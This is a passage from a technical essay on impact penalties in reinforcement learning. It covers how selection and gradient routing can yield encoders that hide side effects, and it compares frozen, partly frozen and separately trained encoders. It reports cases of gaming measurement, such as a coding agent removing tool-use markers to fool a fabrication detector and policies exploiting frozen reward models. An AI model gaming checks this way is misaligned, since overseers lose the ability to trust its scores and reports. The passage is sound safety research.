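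Researchers could use ALM for the comparison described earlier, between agents whose penalty also updates the encoder directly and agents whose penalty enters only through the reward. ALM's encoder already receives a gradient from predicted reward, so the researchers would only have to add the penalty to the encoder's objective and count broken vases in the simulator. If the measured penalty fell further when it updated the encoder, without a matching fall in breakages, they could then check whether the encodings no longer represented the vase or only represented it with smaller values.

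## Selection among encoders without any gradient

A frozen encoder or a stop-gradient limits how training can change the vase entry within one run. But designers usually train several agents, with different encoders, settings or random starting weights, and keep the one with the best score, a form of selection that needs no gradient. If the score is the penalised return (the task reward minus the measured penalty), an agent can have the best score because its encoder barely represents the vase.

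### Twenty encoders

In an invented example, designers train 20 robots, each with its own frozen encoder. The detour earns a reward of 1.0. The shortcut earns 1.2, but the robot breaks the vase and incurs a measured penalty of w², where w is again the size of the vase entry. The value of w varies randomly between encoders, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. Each robot learns the route that scores better under its own encoder, so it takes the shortcut if its w is below about 0.447.

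Any robot on the shortcut then outscores any robot on the detour, so if at least one robot takes the shortcut, the one with the smallest w scores highest. The smallest of n such values is 1/(n + 1) on average, which for 20 encoders is 1/21, or about 0.048. By coincidence, joint training shrank the vase entry to the same value in the toy model at λ = 1. Here the designers got a small w without any update, by picking the encoder that was already worst at showing the damage.

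| Robots trained | Smallest w, on average | Chance that the best scorer breaks the vase |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 45% |
| 2 | 0.33 | 69% |
| 5 | 0.17 | 95% |
| 20 | 0.048 | 99.999% |

More than half of the 20 robots take the detour on average. A careful robot is usually available, and the designers discard it.

### Changing the selection score

Suppose the designers keep the same 20 robots but change the score they use to choose among them. The externally defined penalty subtracts 1 for a broken vase. We assume the designers choose at random among robots with equal scores.

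| Selection score | Shortcut | Detour | Robot chosen | Average w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward minus measured penalty | 1.2 − w² | 1.0 | Breaks the vase | 0.048 |
| Task reward alone | 1.2 | 1.0 | Breaks the vase | 0.22 |
| Task reward minus external penalty | 0.2 | 1.0 | Takes the detour | 0.72 |

Leaving the measured penalty out of the score removes the preference for the very smallest w, but it doesn't protect the vase, because task reward alone still favours the shortcut. To protect the vase, the designers have to include the actual damage in the score.

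Even a good score under the external penalty shows only that w was large enough for this room. In another room, where the shortcut earns 1.3, the chosen robot will break the vase if its w is below about 0.548, which happens about 18% of the time. Also, if the external score counts vases but not windows, and breaking a window saves time, selection still favours encoders that miss windows.

### Where selection enters ordinary training

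Hyperparameters are settings, such as learning rate or network width, that gradient updates don't adjust. Designers often search for good ones automatically. In *On the Importance of Hyperparameter Optimization for Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Rajan and colleagues (2021) tuned an agent that plans with a learned model of its environment. Because a more accurate model doesn't always lead to a higher return, they scored each setting by the average return over its three most recent trials.

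In HalfCheetah, a simulated runner, some of the agents tuned by the search learned to cartwheel rather than run, and a few went so fast that the simulator failed with an overflow error. The agents tuned by the search got about ten times as much reward as agents with hand-tuned settings. The search found an unplanned way to score well, but this isn't evidence about encoders, because cartwheeling was a real change in behaviour and these agents had no impact penalty.

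*Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues, 2017) introduced population-based training (PBT), which also selects during training. PBT trains many agents at once and ranks them at intervals. In one common version, the program replaces each agent in the bottom fifth with a copy of a random agent from the top fifth, then multiplies each copied hyperparameter by 0.8 or 1.2. The score used for ranking doesn't have to be differentiable or match the training loss. Jaderberg and colleagues scored reinforcement learning agents by their rewards from the last ten episodes.

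The program copies an agent's weights along with its hyperparameters, so an encoder spreads with the policy that uses it. A stop-gradient has no effect on this copying. Suppose one robot among 20 has an encoder without a vase entry, and this puts it at the top of the ranking. The number of robots with that encoder will grow on average from 1 to 2, 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20, so the encoder will take about six rounds to spread to the whole population.

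Timing can make this worse. *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (2021) describes PBT as greedy because it favours what scores best now, even if that leads to worse results later. Early in training, all 20 robots may still be taking the shortcut. A robot with w = 0.9 then scores 0.39, while one with w = 0.1 scores 1.19. The robots whose encoders show the vase best make up the bottom fifth, and PBT may replace them before they learn the detour.

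*Robust Disentanglement of a Few Factors at a Time* (2020) already applies PBT to learned representations. *Bayesian Generational Population-Based Training* (Wan, Lu and colleagues, 2022) extends the search to network architectures, so a score can also influence how much capacity an encoder has.

Choosing a checkpoint, a copy of the agent saved during training, is selection within a single run. Suppose a stop-gradient blocks the penalty's gradient from reaching the encoder, but w still falls from 0.9 to 0.6 to 0.3 through disuse. If the robot always learns the better route, its penalised return at these three checkpoints is 1.0, 1.0 and 1.11. A designer who picks the checkpoint with the highest return will therefore pick the third, where the robot breaks vases.

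Developers also select when they redesign an agent and keep the changes that help. *The Optimizer Is the Agent* (2026) describes an automated search that raised an agent's return on HalfCheetah from 3,512 to 7,622 and recorded about 69 failed experiments. The search kept wider networks and normalised observations, among other changes, and both of these can affect what a network represents. A team that tries several encoders and keeps the one with the highest penalised return is running the same kind of search, and it can end up with an encoder that misses vases even if nobody on the team wants one.

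### Hidden incentives

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tested whether selection can produce behaviour that ordinary training does not. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in an algorithm's data that the algorithm causes. For example, a news recommender can predict clicks better by learning what its readers like, or by driving away those who are hard to predict.

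They distinguish three properties of an incentive for a behaviour. The incentive is *present* if the behaviour would improve performance. It is *revealed* to a learner if the learner, given enough capacity and experience, would learn the behaviour more often than by chance, and *hidden* otherwise. A learner *pursues* the incentive if it behaves that way.

They built two small problems, which they call unit tests, with an incentive to change the data that ordinary training should leave hidden. In the first, a program predicts two random numbers at every step. Both average zero, so zero is the best guess for each. But if the guess for the second number exceeds 0.5, the first number will be exactly zero at the next step. A guess just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error now and removes all uncertainty about the first number at the next step. A program that learns to guess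 above 0.5 for the second number fails the test.

In the second test, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the current reward by 0.5 and raises the next one by 1. Always cooperating earns 0 per step, and always defecting earns −0.5. The training algorithm counts only the current reward, so the agent should learn to defect, and it fails the test if it mostly cooperates.

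Without population-based training (PBT), the learners almost never failed either test. With PBT, large populations often failed, even though PBT scored learners by the same loss or reward that ordinary training used, measured at the last step before each round of copying. Failures were more common with shorter intervals between rounds and with larger populations. Krueger and colleagues tried populations of 10, 100 and 1,000 in the second test. A large population is more likely to contain an unusual learner that cooperates, which PBT then copies.

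Two explanations have been proposed for why population-based training (PBT) can produce cooperation. First, PBT can favour behaviour that increases reward over several steps, because it compares learners after those steps have passed. But it also produced cooperation when it copied learners after every step, so the longer horizon can't fully explain the result. Second, an agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated a step ago, so it tends to be receiving the benefit of that earlier cooperation. Suppose five agents all cooperate and earn 0. If one switches to defecting, it earns 0.5 once and −0.5 at each later step, so PBT may copy it briefly but soon goes back to copying the cooperators.

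A correlation like this can matter even without selection. When Krueger and colleagues set up special starting conditions, a simple Q-learning agent that counted only immediate reward learned to cooperate most of the time in 10 of 30 runs. Without those conditions, the agent always learned to defect.

In their terms, an incentive to omit the vase is present whenever a smaller w raises the penalised return. A stop-gradient hides that incentive from the gradient update, but selection by penalised return can reveal it again. The experiments support this general point about an outer loop of selection, but they don't test encoders. The learners had neither a learned encoding nor an impact penalty, and they improved their scores by changing their future data, whereas an encoder that omits the vase improves the score by changing how the program measures the damage.

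### Context swapping

Krueger and colleagues also proposed a remedy, context swapping, in which the learners rotate through separate copies of the environment. If an agent cooperates, the next agent to arrive collects the benefit, so cooperating no longer raises the first agent's score relative to the others. In both unit tests, this reduced failures to almost the level seen without PBT. The exceptions were small populations with frequent copying, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

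Krueger and colleagues simulated a news recommender that learns to predict which of ten types of article a user will choose. Showing an article raises the user's interest in that topic, and users who like what they see come back more often. Population-based training (PBT) improved accuracy faster, but it also made users' interests shift faster and further. The extra shift appeared only among recommenders with accuracy above 60%. Context swapping didn't noticeably reduce the shift under PBT. Krueger and colleagues think context swapping suits this simulation poorly because the copies of the environment become different over time, so a good recommendation in one may be a bad one in another.

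I expect context swapping to fail for the vase too, but for a different reason. Swapping works when the benefit stays in the environment, where another agent collects it. A robot takes its encoder to every room, so rotating the robots does not remove the advantage of a small w.

### Later evidence on selection

*The Little Scientist* (2026) describes the closest parallel to selecting among the 20 encoders. Language-model agents wrote solutions to a genomics problem, and the researchers scored each solution on a small test and on a full benchmark. They then drew N one-shot solutions from a pool of 114 and kept the one that did best on the small test. As N grew, the chosen solution's benchmark score fell, because the draw was more likely to include a solution that scored well by exploiting a weakness in the small test. In a second pool of 83 without such solutions, the benchmark score rose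 with N and then levelled off.

Selection can also favour a candidate that interferes with the measurement. The forum post *Treacherous turns in the wild* describes how the computer scientist Charles Ofria tried to limit how fast simulated organisms replicated. His program tested each mutant in a separate environment and deleted it if it replicated faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to stop replicating during the test, even though they had no gradient to follow and no understanding of the test.

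Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, found a more recent case in coding agents that rewrite their own software around a frozen language model. One experiment was meant to stop the model from making up results for tools it had never used. The software recorded special markers when it really ran a tool, and a detector counted a fake if those markers appeared in the model's own text. One agent got the perfect score of 2.0 without solving the problem, by removing the markers from the record. The best agent that hadn't cheated scored 1.67.

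This is the nearest analogue to selecting an encoder that omits the vase, because the search changed what the detector could detect even though the model was frozen. The analogy is imperfect because a language model wrote the changes, and it may have found that solution much more readily than random variation would.

External measurements can expose this kind of false progress. *A-Evolve-Training* (2026) describes an automated system that repeatedly redesigned the later training of a 30-billion-parameter language model. The internal metric reached record highs while the external score stayed between 0.84 and 0.85. After that, the system accepted internal gains only when an external check confirmed them.

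### When selection has little effect

With few candidates, the best scorer is less likely to have a very small w, although the table above shows that even five can be enough. The variation in w among candidates matters more than their number. If all 20 encoders had w between 0.8 and 1, the highest possible score on the shortcut would be 0.56, so every robot would take the detour and selection by penalised return could not pick one that breaks the vase.

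PBT can supply new variation. If one of its hyperparameters scaled the vase entry, four reductions in a row would take w from 1 to 0.41, and one in 16 sequences of four changes consists entirely of reductions. Until w falls below 0.447, selection does not favour smaller values, because every robot on the detour scores 1.0. Below that value, selection favours each further reduction.

*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) states more generally that selection changes how common a fault is only if the fault's frequency varies with score. In a test on a language model that exploited its reward, that frequency varied by less than ten percentage points across the range of scores. Choosing the best of several answers should therefore have made little difference, and training without any selection did suppress the fault about as well as anything else. The model's behaviour still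 changed a lot, evidently for reasons other than selection. In the vase example, the fault's frequency rises as steeply as it can with score, since every robot that scores above 1.0 breaks the vase.

Noise in the returns weakens the relation. If the return from one episode has a standard deviation of 0.5, the average over ten episodes has a standard deviation of about 0.16, which is close to the 0.2 advantage from the shortcut. A single comparison would then often pick a robot that was just lucky. PBT makes many comparisons, so a small but lasting advantage can still spread.

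Designers can also select on one score and report another. Jaderberg and colleagues did this with networks that generate images, to avoid directly optimising the quality score they reported. Compared with their best baseline, PBT raised the selection score from 6.39 to 6.80 and the reported score from 6.45 to 6.89, so the improvement carried over. For a robot, the equivalent check would be whether it breaks fewer vases as the measured penalty falls. If designers then also select robots by the number of broken vases, they will need another measure of damage for the final test.

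## Freezing the encoder before the penalty is applied

If designers fix the encoder's parameters before they switch on the impact penalty, later training can't shrink the vase entry, so within a single run the robot can lower the measured penalty only by behaving differently. Selecting among several frozen encoders can still favour one that barely shows the vase. Turner and colleagues built the main working example, a SafeLife agent whose encoder and penalty they trained one after the other over 5 million steps.

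### Which paths each stage closes

The agent first takes 100,000 random steps, collecting frames to train a variational autoencoder. The autoencoder's loss combines reconstruction error with a term that keeps the encodings close to a standard normal distribution. The impact penalty does not exist yet, so its gradient cannot reach the encoder. Because the actions are random, no learned policy influences which frames the encoder trains on.

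Turner and colleagues then fix the encoder and use its output, a single number, as the auxiliary reward. For 1 million steps, a Q-network learns how much of that reward the agent can still collect after each action. If the encoder could still change during this training, it could produce a constant output, which would be trivial for the Q-network to fit and would reduce the later penalty to zero. With the encoder fixed, the Q-network has to fit a reward that training cannot change.

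For the last 3.9 million steps they fix the Q-network as well, and a new PPO agent trains on the task reward minus the penalty. A frozen encoder alone would leave a gap here. The penalty is the difference between two of the Q-network's estimates, so if the network's parameters could still move, training could bring the estimates together without touching the encoder. (The paper's pseudocode puts both stages inside an outer loop, which read literally would alternate between them, but the text says that the Q-network stays fixed.)

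The PPO agent also has its own network, which reads the game's internal state. The autoencoder receives only downsized greyscale images of the screen, and its output feeds only the penalty. No policy or value loss reaches the encoder, and PPO treats the penalty as a plain number, so the design blocks the measurement term in several ways. Freezing also stops the encoder's own loss from changing it. If the autoencoder had kept training on the policy's frames, it could have lost features once the policy stopped visiting the situations that showed them.

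### Side effects by task

The side-effect score follows Wainwright and Eckersley's measure of damage to the green cells. Disturbing one green pattern adds about 4. The program computes the score from the board, so a poor encoding can't improve it. The table compares the penalised agent with a PPO agent trained on the task reward alone.

| Task | Side effects, relative to PPO | Task reward, relative to PPO |
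|---|---|---|
| append-still-easy: create patterns, no spawners | 27.8% | Higher from step 2.8 million |
| prune-still-easy: remove unwanted cells | About 75% | About the same |
| append-still: as the first, with more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| append-spawn: create patterns among spawners | 39% | 111% |

The best result comes from append-still-easy, the only task on which Turner and colleagues tuned their settings. On prune-still-easy the penalty removed only a quarter of the side effects, and they don't explain why. They also tested the agents on their training levels, eight per set, so the results give little evidence of how a frozen encoder performs on new levels.

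On prune-still-easy and append-still, an agent trained with a cruder penalty, the cell-by-cell comparison with the starting state described earlier, caused fewer side effects than the one with the frozen encoder, although it earned less reward. On append-spawn, where new cells keep appearing by themselves, the agent with the cruder penalty wandered about and usually earned no reward. Much of the frozen encoder's advantage on that task probably comes from attainable utility, which only lightly penalizes changes that the agent can easily reverse and doesn't use the starting state as its baseline.

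### A random projection and longer encodings

In one variant, Turner and colleagues skipped the autoencoder and used a randomly weighted sum of the shrunken picture's pixels as the auxiliary reward. This had almost no benefit on prune-still-easy, and on append-still it did slightly worse than the autoencoder on both reward and side effects. On append-spawn it matched the autoencoder's reward and removed 48% of PPO's side effects. Turner and colleagues write in one sentence that the variant did very poorly on append-spawn, but the 48% figure and their later discussion contradict that.

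They also varied the length of the encoding on append-still-easy, from 1 entry to 4, 16 and 64. Side effects mostly increased with length, even though a longer encoding can record more kinds of damage. The auxiliary rewards from longer encodings were harder to learn, which presumably left the Q-network with poor estimates that stayed fixed for the rest of training. A frozen encoding can therefore contain information about a broken pattern that never affects the penalty.

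There were exceptions. When every episode took place in a new level, 16 entries showed that the agent could cut side effects considerably without losing reward. The penalised agent also did less damage than PPO for every number of levels, even in its worst setting.

In the sweep, which used the same task but different random levels, the default settings left just over half of PPO's side effects, rather than the headline 27.8%. The reduction in side effects looks real, but its size is uncertain.

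### What the SafeLife study did not compare

In every version with an auxiliary reward, the function that produced the reward stayed fixed. The random projection was fixed from the start and the autoencoder after 100,000 steps, so comparing them shows that the content of a fixed encoding matters, but not whether freezing helps. To test whether freezing caused any of the benefit, Turner and colleagues would have needed an agent whose encoder kept training during the last 3.9 million steps, with a Q-network that was continually updated to match it.

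On append-still-easy, the penalised agent learned its task faster than PPO once the penalty began. Turner and colleagues suspect that the penalty acted as a shaping reward, meaning extra feedback that happens to guide the agent towards the task. An encoder that kept learning might have provided this feedback too, so the benefit could have come from something other than freezing the encoder.

### Fixed random features and learned ones

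*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) directly compared fixed and changing encoders, but with a curiosity reward instead of an impact penalty. The agents were trained on curiosity alone. A model predicts the encoding of the next observation, and the agent's reward is the prediction error. If the encoder changes during training, the same event earns different rewards at different times, and the model has to predict encodings that keep changing.

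Burda and colleagues wanted features that were compact, contained the important information and stayed stable. A network with random, fixed weights is stable but may miss important information. Their main alternative was an encoder that kept learning by predicting the agent's actions from the observations before and after them. They judged the agents by game score, which the agents never received as a reward.

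The learned features did better than the random ones in 55% of 48 Atari games, which is close to a tie. Agents with learned features beat an agent that pressed buttons at random in 75% of the games, compared with 70% for agents with random features. A variational autoencoder that kept training was somewhat unstable, and its features did no better than the other two kinds.

The difference was clearer when the agents moved to new levels. Agents trained on Level 1-1 of Super Mario Bros. with either kind of feature carried over what they had learned to Level 1-2. On Level 1-3, where the colours change from day to night, only the learned features helped. Burda and colleagues call for more tests before generalising from this.

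These results suggest that a fixed encoder for an impact penalty needn't be much worse than a learned one in familiar environments. They don't test whether a penalty would have damaged a learned encoder, because the learned encoders here trained on their own losses and received no gradient from the curiosity reward.

### Damage that the early data never showed

Burda and colleagues could have trained an encoder in advance and then frozen it, as Turner and colleagues later did, but they warn that data from random actions are biased towards the agent's starting point. For example, if a robot on an open floor moves one step in a random direction 400 times per episode, it typically ends up about √400 = 20 steps from where it began. The chance that it ends more than 60 steps away is about e⁻⁹, or one in 8,000. A collection of 100,000 steps contains only 250 such episodes, so it will probably include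 almost nothing from a room 60 steps away, and the frozen encoder may not represent the vases there.

Turner and colleagues converted the SafeLife frames to greyscale before encoding them, so the encoder could not distinguish a green cell from a cell of another colour with the same brightness. Their penalty could still register that a pattern was gone, but a designer who cared about one colour more than another could not have recovered that difference from the encoding.

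For append-spawn, the autoencoder and the Q-network were trained on levels both with and without spawners. This is a sensible precaution if designers know in advance which situations the agent will meet, but a robot in someone's home will meet objects they didn't anticipate.

Designers can also start from an encoder that someone else has trained on a huge collection of images, which has at least been exposed to many kinds of objects. But such encoders are not interchangeable. Srivastava, Sathish and Rao (2026), in *Toward Planning Representations That Separate Task Structure from Visual Content*, trained agents to find a named object in a simulated house, then changed the walls, lighting and objects' appearance while leaving the layout alone. These are the shares of successful runs:

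| PPO agent's encoder | Training house | Same house, new appearance |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with the policy | 0.93 | 0.29 |
| Frozen DINOv2 | 0.92 | 0.66 |
| Frozen I-JEPA | 0.90 | 0.39 |
| Frozen MAE | 0.92 | 0.26 |

DINOv2, I-JEPA and MAE are image encoders trained in different ways, and all three look equally good in the house used for training. The experiment measured whether a policy could still act on the features, not whether distances between features track damage. The agents could not move or break any objects.

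*Sensorimotor Alignment* (2026) reanalyses results for 14 frozen encoders on 21 robot tasks. One of the learning methods comes closer to the form of an impact penalty, because the robot's reward depends on the distance between the encoding of what it sees and the encoding of what an expert saw. The robots' performance correlated strongly with a score that the paper computes for each encoder without training a policy, but the correlation was weaker when the learning method relied less on the frozen encoding. So the choice of frozen encoder matters a good deal when designers compute a reward from distances, and the same should hold for a penalty.

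### Policies that find what the encoder misses

Freezing the encoder stops it from changing to lower the penalty, but the policy can still learn to do damage that barely changes the encoding. Suppose, as before, that the shortcut earns 10 and breaks a vase, the detour earns 9 and λ is 5. Breaking the vase moves the frozen encoding by 1. Suppose a third route also earns 10 but breaks a window, which moves the encoding by only 0.1. After the penalty, the shortcut scores 5, the detour 9 and the window route 9.5, so the robot learns to break the window.

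Raising λ helps when the encoder is frozen, unlike when the penalty could reshape it. Above λ = 10, the detour scores higher. But any harmless change that moves the encoding by 0.1 is then also penalized by more than a full point, and the robot may stop doing much. If the window doesn't appear in the encoding, no λ is large enough to make the detour score higher.

*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) provides recent evidence that policies do this with frozen networks. The researchers trained robot policies to open the middle one of several drawers, using reward models that score camera images of an attempt. Training against one such model, Robometer, raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points, but it also raised the rate of failures from opening the wrong drawer by 10.9 points. Training the same policy on the simulator's own record of task completion raised success by 13.9 points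 and wrong-drawer failures by 1.6 points, a change well within the error.

Beforehand, Robometer was hardly better than guessing at telling successes from wrong-drawer failures, with an AUC of 0.54. It looked reliable because its AUC for telling successes from all failures was 0.85, but most failures were attempts in which little happened, which are easy to recognise.

The explanation Luo and colleagues give is simple enough to calculate. If training raises the score while keeping the policy close to its starting point, the best policy gives each outcome a probability proportional to

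p₀ · exp(r / η)

where p₀ is the outcome's original probability, r is its score and η sets how strongly training holds the policy back. The drawer policy started with 17.2% successes, 14.1% wrong-drawer failures and 68.7% other failures. Take invented scores of 0.6 for the first two and 0.2 for the rest, with η = 0.4. Successes then rise to about 30% and wrong-drawer failures to about 25%. Both grow at the expense of the attempts in which little happened, and a designer who tracks only the success rate sees improvement.

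Before training anything, Luo and colleagues used this reasoning to predict which of three arrangements in a cube-stacking task would go wrong. In that arrangement, the share of attempts in which the robot stacked the wrong cube rose from 20% to 69%. In the other two, training removed the error. The drawer effect also appeared on a real robot arm, where wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3% to 24.2%.

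Robometer is a task reward, not an impact penalty, so this evidence comes from a related system. But a drawer opened by mistake is much like a side effect, and the frozen scorer barely distinguished it from success. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey mostly about language models, describes the same mechanism in a more general form, in which an evaluator compresses its input and training exploits cases that look the same after compression.

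Luo and colleagues' remedy used information from outside the reward model. They re-rendered each attempt with every object the instruction didn't name returned to its original place, then scored those frames. The wrong drawer now appeared in its starting position, so opening it further no longer raised the score, and wrong-drawer failures rose by only 1.9 points. A simulator can do this because it records where everything is. Designers of an impact penalty could use the same record to measure the damage directly.

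### What the policy loses

The usual argument against freezing is that the agent performs worse. In *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a robot policy to imitate demonstrations, with an encoder that started from DINOv2. The policy succeeded in 97.0% of trials on a set of simulated tasks when the encoder could adapt, but in only 77.2% when it was frozen. Training the encoder with the policy from random weights gave 78.1%, so freezing removed the whole benefit of pretraining. They also trained a small network to predict the robot's actions from the visual features. It explained 81% of the variance with the adapted encoder and 24% with the frozen one.

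*Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder* (2026) compares single runs of Pong that differ only in whether a randomly initialised encoder trains. With centred pixel values, agents with the frozen encoder needed 1.4 to 2.3 times as many steps to reach a score of 18.

Other results favour freezing, mostly where the test looks different from the training. In *One Phase Is Enough*, Marangola, Bronars and colleagues (2026) trained robot arms in simulation with a frozen encoder, then tested them in the real world. Their best method inserted a peg in 66.7% of real trials, against 23.3% for a policy that imitated a teacher, also with a frozen encoder. When they unfroze the encoder during imitation, real-world performance fell further on two tasks. In *Pre-trained Visual Representations Generalize Where it Matters in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Jones, Zhou and Pattinson (2025)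 likewise found that pretrained encoders did much better than encoders trained from scratch when the scene changed severely. Results were mixed in *TD-JEPA* (2025), where frozen features sometimes beat full fine-tuning in a maze task but held the agent back in a set of control tasks.

### Partly frozen encoders

Many engineers compromise by freezing only part of the encoder. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning Through Adaptively Pretrained Visual Encoder* (2025) freezes the first three layers and trains the last one together with the agent's model of the world. Jones and colleagues found that training only part of the encoder gave the best average performance under the most extreme changes.

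Leaving the last layer trainable may be a good compromise for control, but it is a poor one for a penalty. If the penalty's gradient reaches that layer, the layer can multiply the vase entry by 0.05, reducing the penalty even though the layers below still detect the vase perfectly.

The same problem can hide in a design that engineers would describe as frozen. Marangola and colleagues write their encoder's output as

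X = sg[f(g(I))]

where I is the camera image, g crops and rescales it, f is the encoder and sg is a stop-gradient. The gradient of the training loss with respect to the encoder's parameters is exactly zero. But the policy doesn't use X directly. A small trainable layer first picks out the parts of X that matter for the task, because the encoder's own one-vector summary was not precise enough for handling objects. If designers added an impact penalty and computed it after that layer, in a loss that passed gradients through it, training could remove the vase there. Everything between the camera and the distance has to stay fixed.

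### A frozen encoder for the penalty alone

The losses that Chen and colleagues measured arise when the policy has to act on frozen features, which an impact penalty doesn't require. In SafeLife, only the penalty used the frozen encoder. The policy had its own trainable network, so freezing didn't limit what it could learn about its surroundings. For designers who can't measure damage externally, this arrangement seems clearly better than having the policy and the penalty share one encoder, whether frozen or not. They can break a vase in front of the camera before training, check that the encoding changes, and rely on the same two images producing the same change afterwards. If the encoder kept learning, the next update could invalidate that check.

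If the policy and the penalty use separate encoders, the policy's encoder may learn to distinguish things that the penalty's frozen encoder does not, such as a window from a wall. The policy can then learn to cause the damage that the penalty misses. Having the policy use the frozen encoder too would make this harder but wouldn't prevent it, since a robot can learn a route through the window from its position alone.

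A frozen encoder may also fail to represent new objects well. If the owner buys a glass sculpture, the policy can train its own encoder and learn to steer around the sculpture or through it, while the penalty's frozen encoder may give the sculpture and its shards nearly the same encoding. Designers could retrain the penalty's encoder with the penalty switched off and then freeze it again. With attainable utility, they would also have to retrain the Q-network, because its estimates are for the old auxiliary reward. Training the Q-network took a million steps in SafeLife.

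## Training the encoder on separate losses and testing what it keeps

The program can briefly unfreeze the penalty's encoder every few hundred steps and retrain it on separate losses. The encoder then keeps learning throughout the run but receives no gradient from the policy or the penalty. Some reinforcement learning agents already train their encoders this way, though their designers did so to make learning stable and weren't considering impact penalties.

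### Encoders that learn in turns

Fujimoto, D'Oro and colleagues (2025), in *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, describe an agent called MR.Q. Its encoder learns to predict the reward, the encoding of the next state and whether the episode ends. The critic and the policy use the encoding as input, but their losses don't update the encoder. The program repeats a cycle of T steps:

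1. It copies the current networks, including the encoder, into target networks, which stay fixed until the next cycle.
2. It updates the encoder T times in a row on the prediction losses.
3. It updates the critic and the policy at each step, with the encoder fixed, until the cycle ends.

The copied encoder supplies the next encoding, which the model has to predict. If the encoder being trained supplied it instead, and could change to make the prediction easier, it could make the prediction perfect by giving every input the same encoding. Fujimoto and colleagues warn that this collapse can happen when the data don't cover all states and actions, or when rewards are rare. When they removed the copy, the average score fell by about 350 points out of 1,000 on a set of simulated control tasks, and by about 150 when the agent saw the same tasks as images. Training the encoder only through the value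 function lowered the scores by about 190 and 70 points, respectively. These scores measure how well the agent did its tasks, so they don't show which features the encoder lost.

An impact penalty would fit into the third step, as a plain number computed with the fixed encoder. But MR.Q's encoder also learns to predict the reward. If designers subtract the penalty from that reward first, the encoder learns to predict a number that depends on its own output, and a feature can fade as described earlier for the value loss. Designers can avoid this by training the encoder to predict only the task reward.

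Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Estimation Bias with Representation Learning in TD Error-Driven Regularization*, keep three copies of the encoder. One trains at every step, the second supplies the inputs for the policy and the critics, and the third, which is older, does the same for their target networks. Every 250 steps the second copy replaces the third and the first replaces the second. The training loss is

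(e(s, a) − sg[e(s′)])²

where e(s, a) is an encoding of the state and action together, e(s′) is the encoding of the next state, and sg is a stop-gradient. For one of their three variants, adding these encoders raised the average return on HalfCheetah from 11,694 to 15,570 and lowered it slightly on another task, from 3,691 to 3,581.

A delayed copy doesn't protect a feature for long. The program replaces the copies every 250 steps, so if the trained encoder drops the vase, the penalty stops registering it within that time. The stop-gradients keep the penalty from directly training the encoder to drop it. Chen, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their encoding mainly captures how states change and may miss information about reward, so they give the critics the original state and action as well. A penalty that compares only encodings can't use information the encodings leave out.

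### How Dreamer and TD-MPC agents route their gradients

TD-MPC2, a widely used agent that plans with a learned model, separates the encoder less completely. According to *Time-Aware World Model for Adaptive Prediction and Control* (2025), it trains the encoder jointly with the model on losses for the next encoding, the reward and the value. *EfficientTDMPC* (2026) describes a recent descendant in which a first backward pass updates the encoder, the model and the critic. A second updates only the policy, whose inputs are detached from the encoder. The value loss therefore affects the encoder, but the policy loss doesn't.

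Dreamer agents learn a model of the world and train their policies on imagined runs. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* explains that DreamerV3's encoder learns mainly by reconstructing observations, while the actor and critic train at the same time. Morihira, Nahar and colleagues (2026) add in *R2-Dreamer* that the value objective also supervises the representation. It is less clear what happens to the policy's gradient. Morihira and colleagues' policy loss treats the imagined returns as constants. *Next Embedding Prediction Makes World Models Stronger* (2026) gives nearly the same formula but says that policy gradients pass through the world model when actions are continuous. A gradient can pass through a network without updating it, so designers would have to check the code to see which parameters the policy's optimiser changes.

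Dreamer 4 is closer to the frozen design. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes first training a tokenizer, which compresses video frames, to reconstruct images with some patches missing. The tokenizer is then frozen, and a large second network is trained to predict its outputs. Losses for imitating actions and predicting rewards later adjust the second network, and in the last phase only the policy and value heads change. A penalty on the tokenizer's output would keep its meaning once the tokenizer is frozen, but a penalty on the second network's internal vectors could change in meaning during the middle phase. Hafner and colleagues mention that training the whole second network in the last phase helps slightly, so some designers may choose not to keep it fixed, and the penalty's meaning could then change in that phase too.

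| Agent | Losses that update the encoder | Does the policy loss update it? |
|---|---|---|
| MR.Q | Next encoding, reward, end of episode | No |
| Three-copy method (Chen, Chen and colleagues) | Next encoding | No |
| *EfficientTDMPC* | Next encoding, reward, value | No |
| DreamerV3 | Reconstruction, next encoding, reward, end of episode, value | Check the code |
| Dreamer 4 (tokenizer) | Reconstruction, before freezing | No |

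### What each loss gives the encoder reason to keep

Blocking the penalty's gradient removes one pressure on the encoder to discard information about the vase, but the auxiliary losses must still train it to keep that information. In the table, o is the observation, z its encoding, a the action and r the reward. A prime marks the next time step, a hat marks a prediction, and y is 1 if a person or simulator has labelled the state as damaged and 0 otherwise.

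| Auxiliary loss | Formula | Damage it would retain | Damage it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | ‖o − ô(z)‖² | A toppled bookcase that fills much of the image | A small crack in a vase |
| Next encoding | ‖ẑ′(z, a) − sg[z′]‖² | A wet floor that makes the wheels slip | A broken vase that affects nothing else in the encoding |
| Inverse dynamics | ‖a − â(z, z′)‖² | A cup that tips as the gripper pushes it | A vase that falls a minute after the robot bumps the shelf |
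| Reward or value | (r − r̂(z, a))², or the same for future reward | Shards that block the robot's route | A broken vase that doesn't affect the reward |
| Labelled damage | −y log ŷ − (1 − y) log(1 − ŷ) | Broken vases, if the labels include them | A scorched table that nobody labelled |

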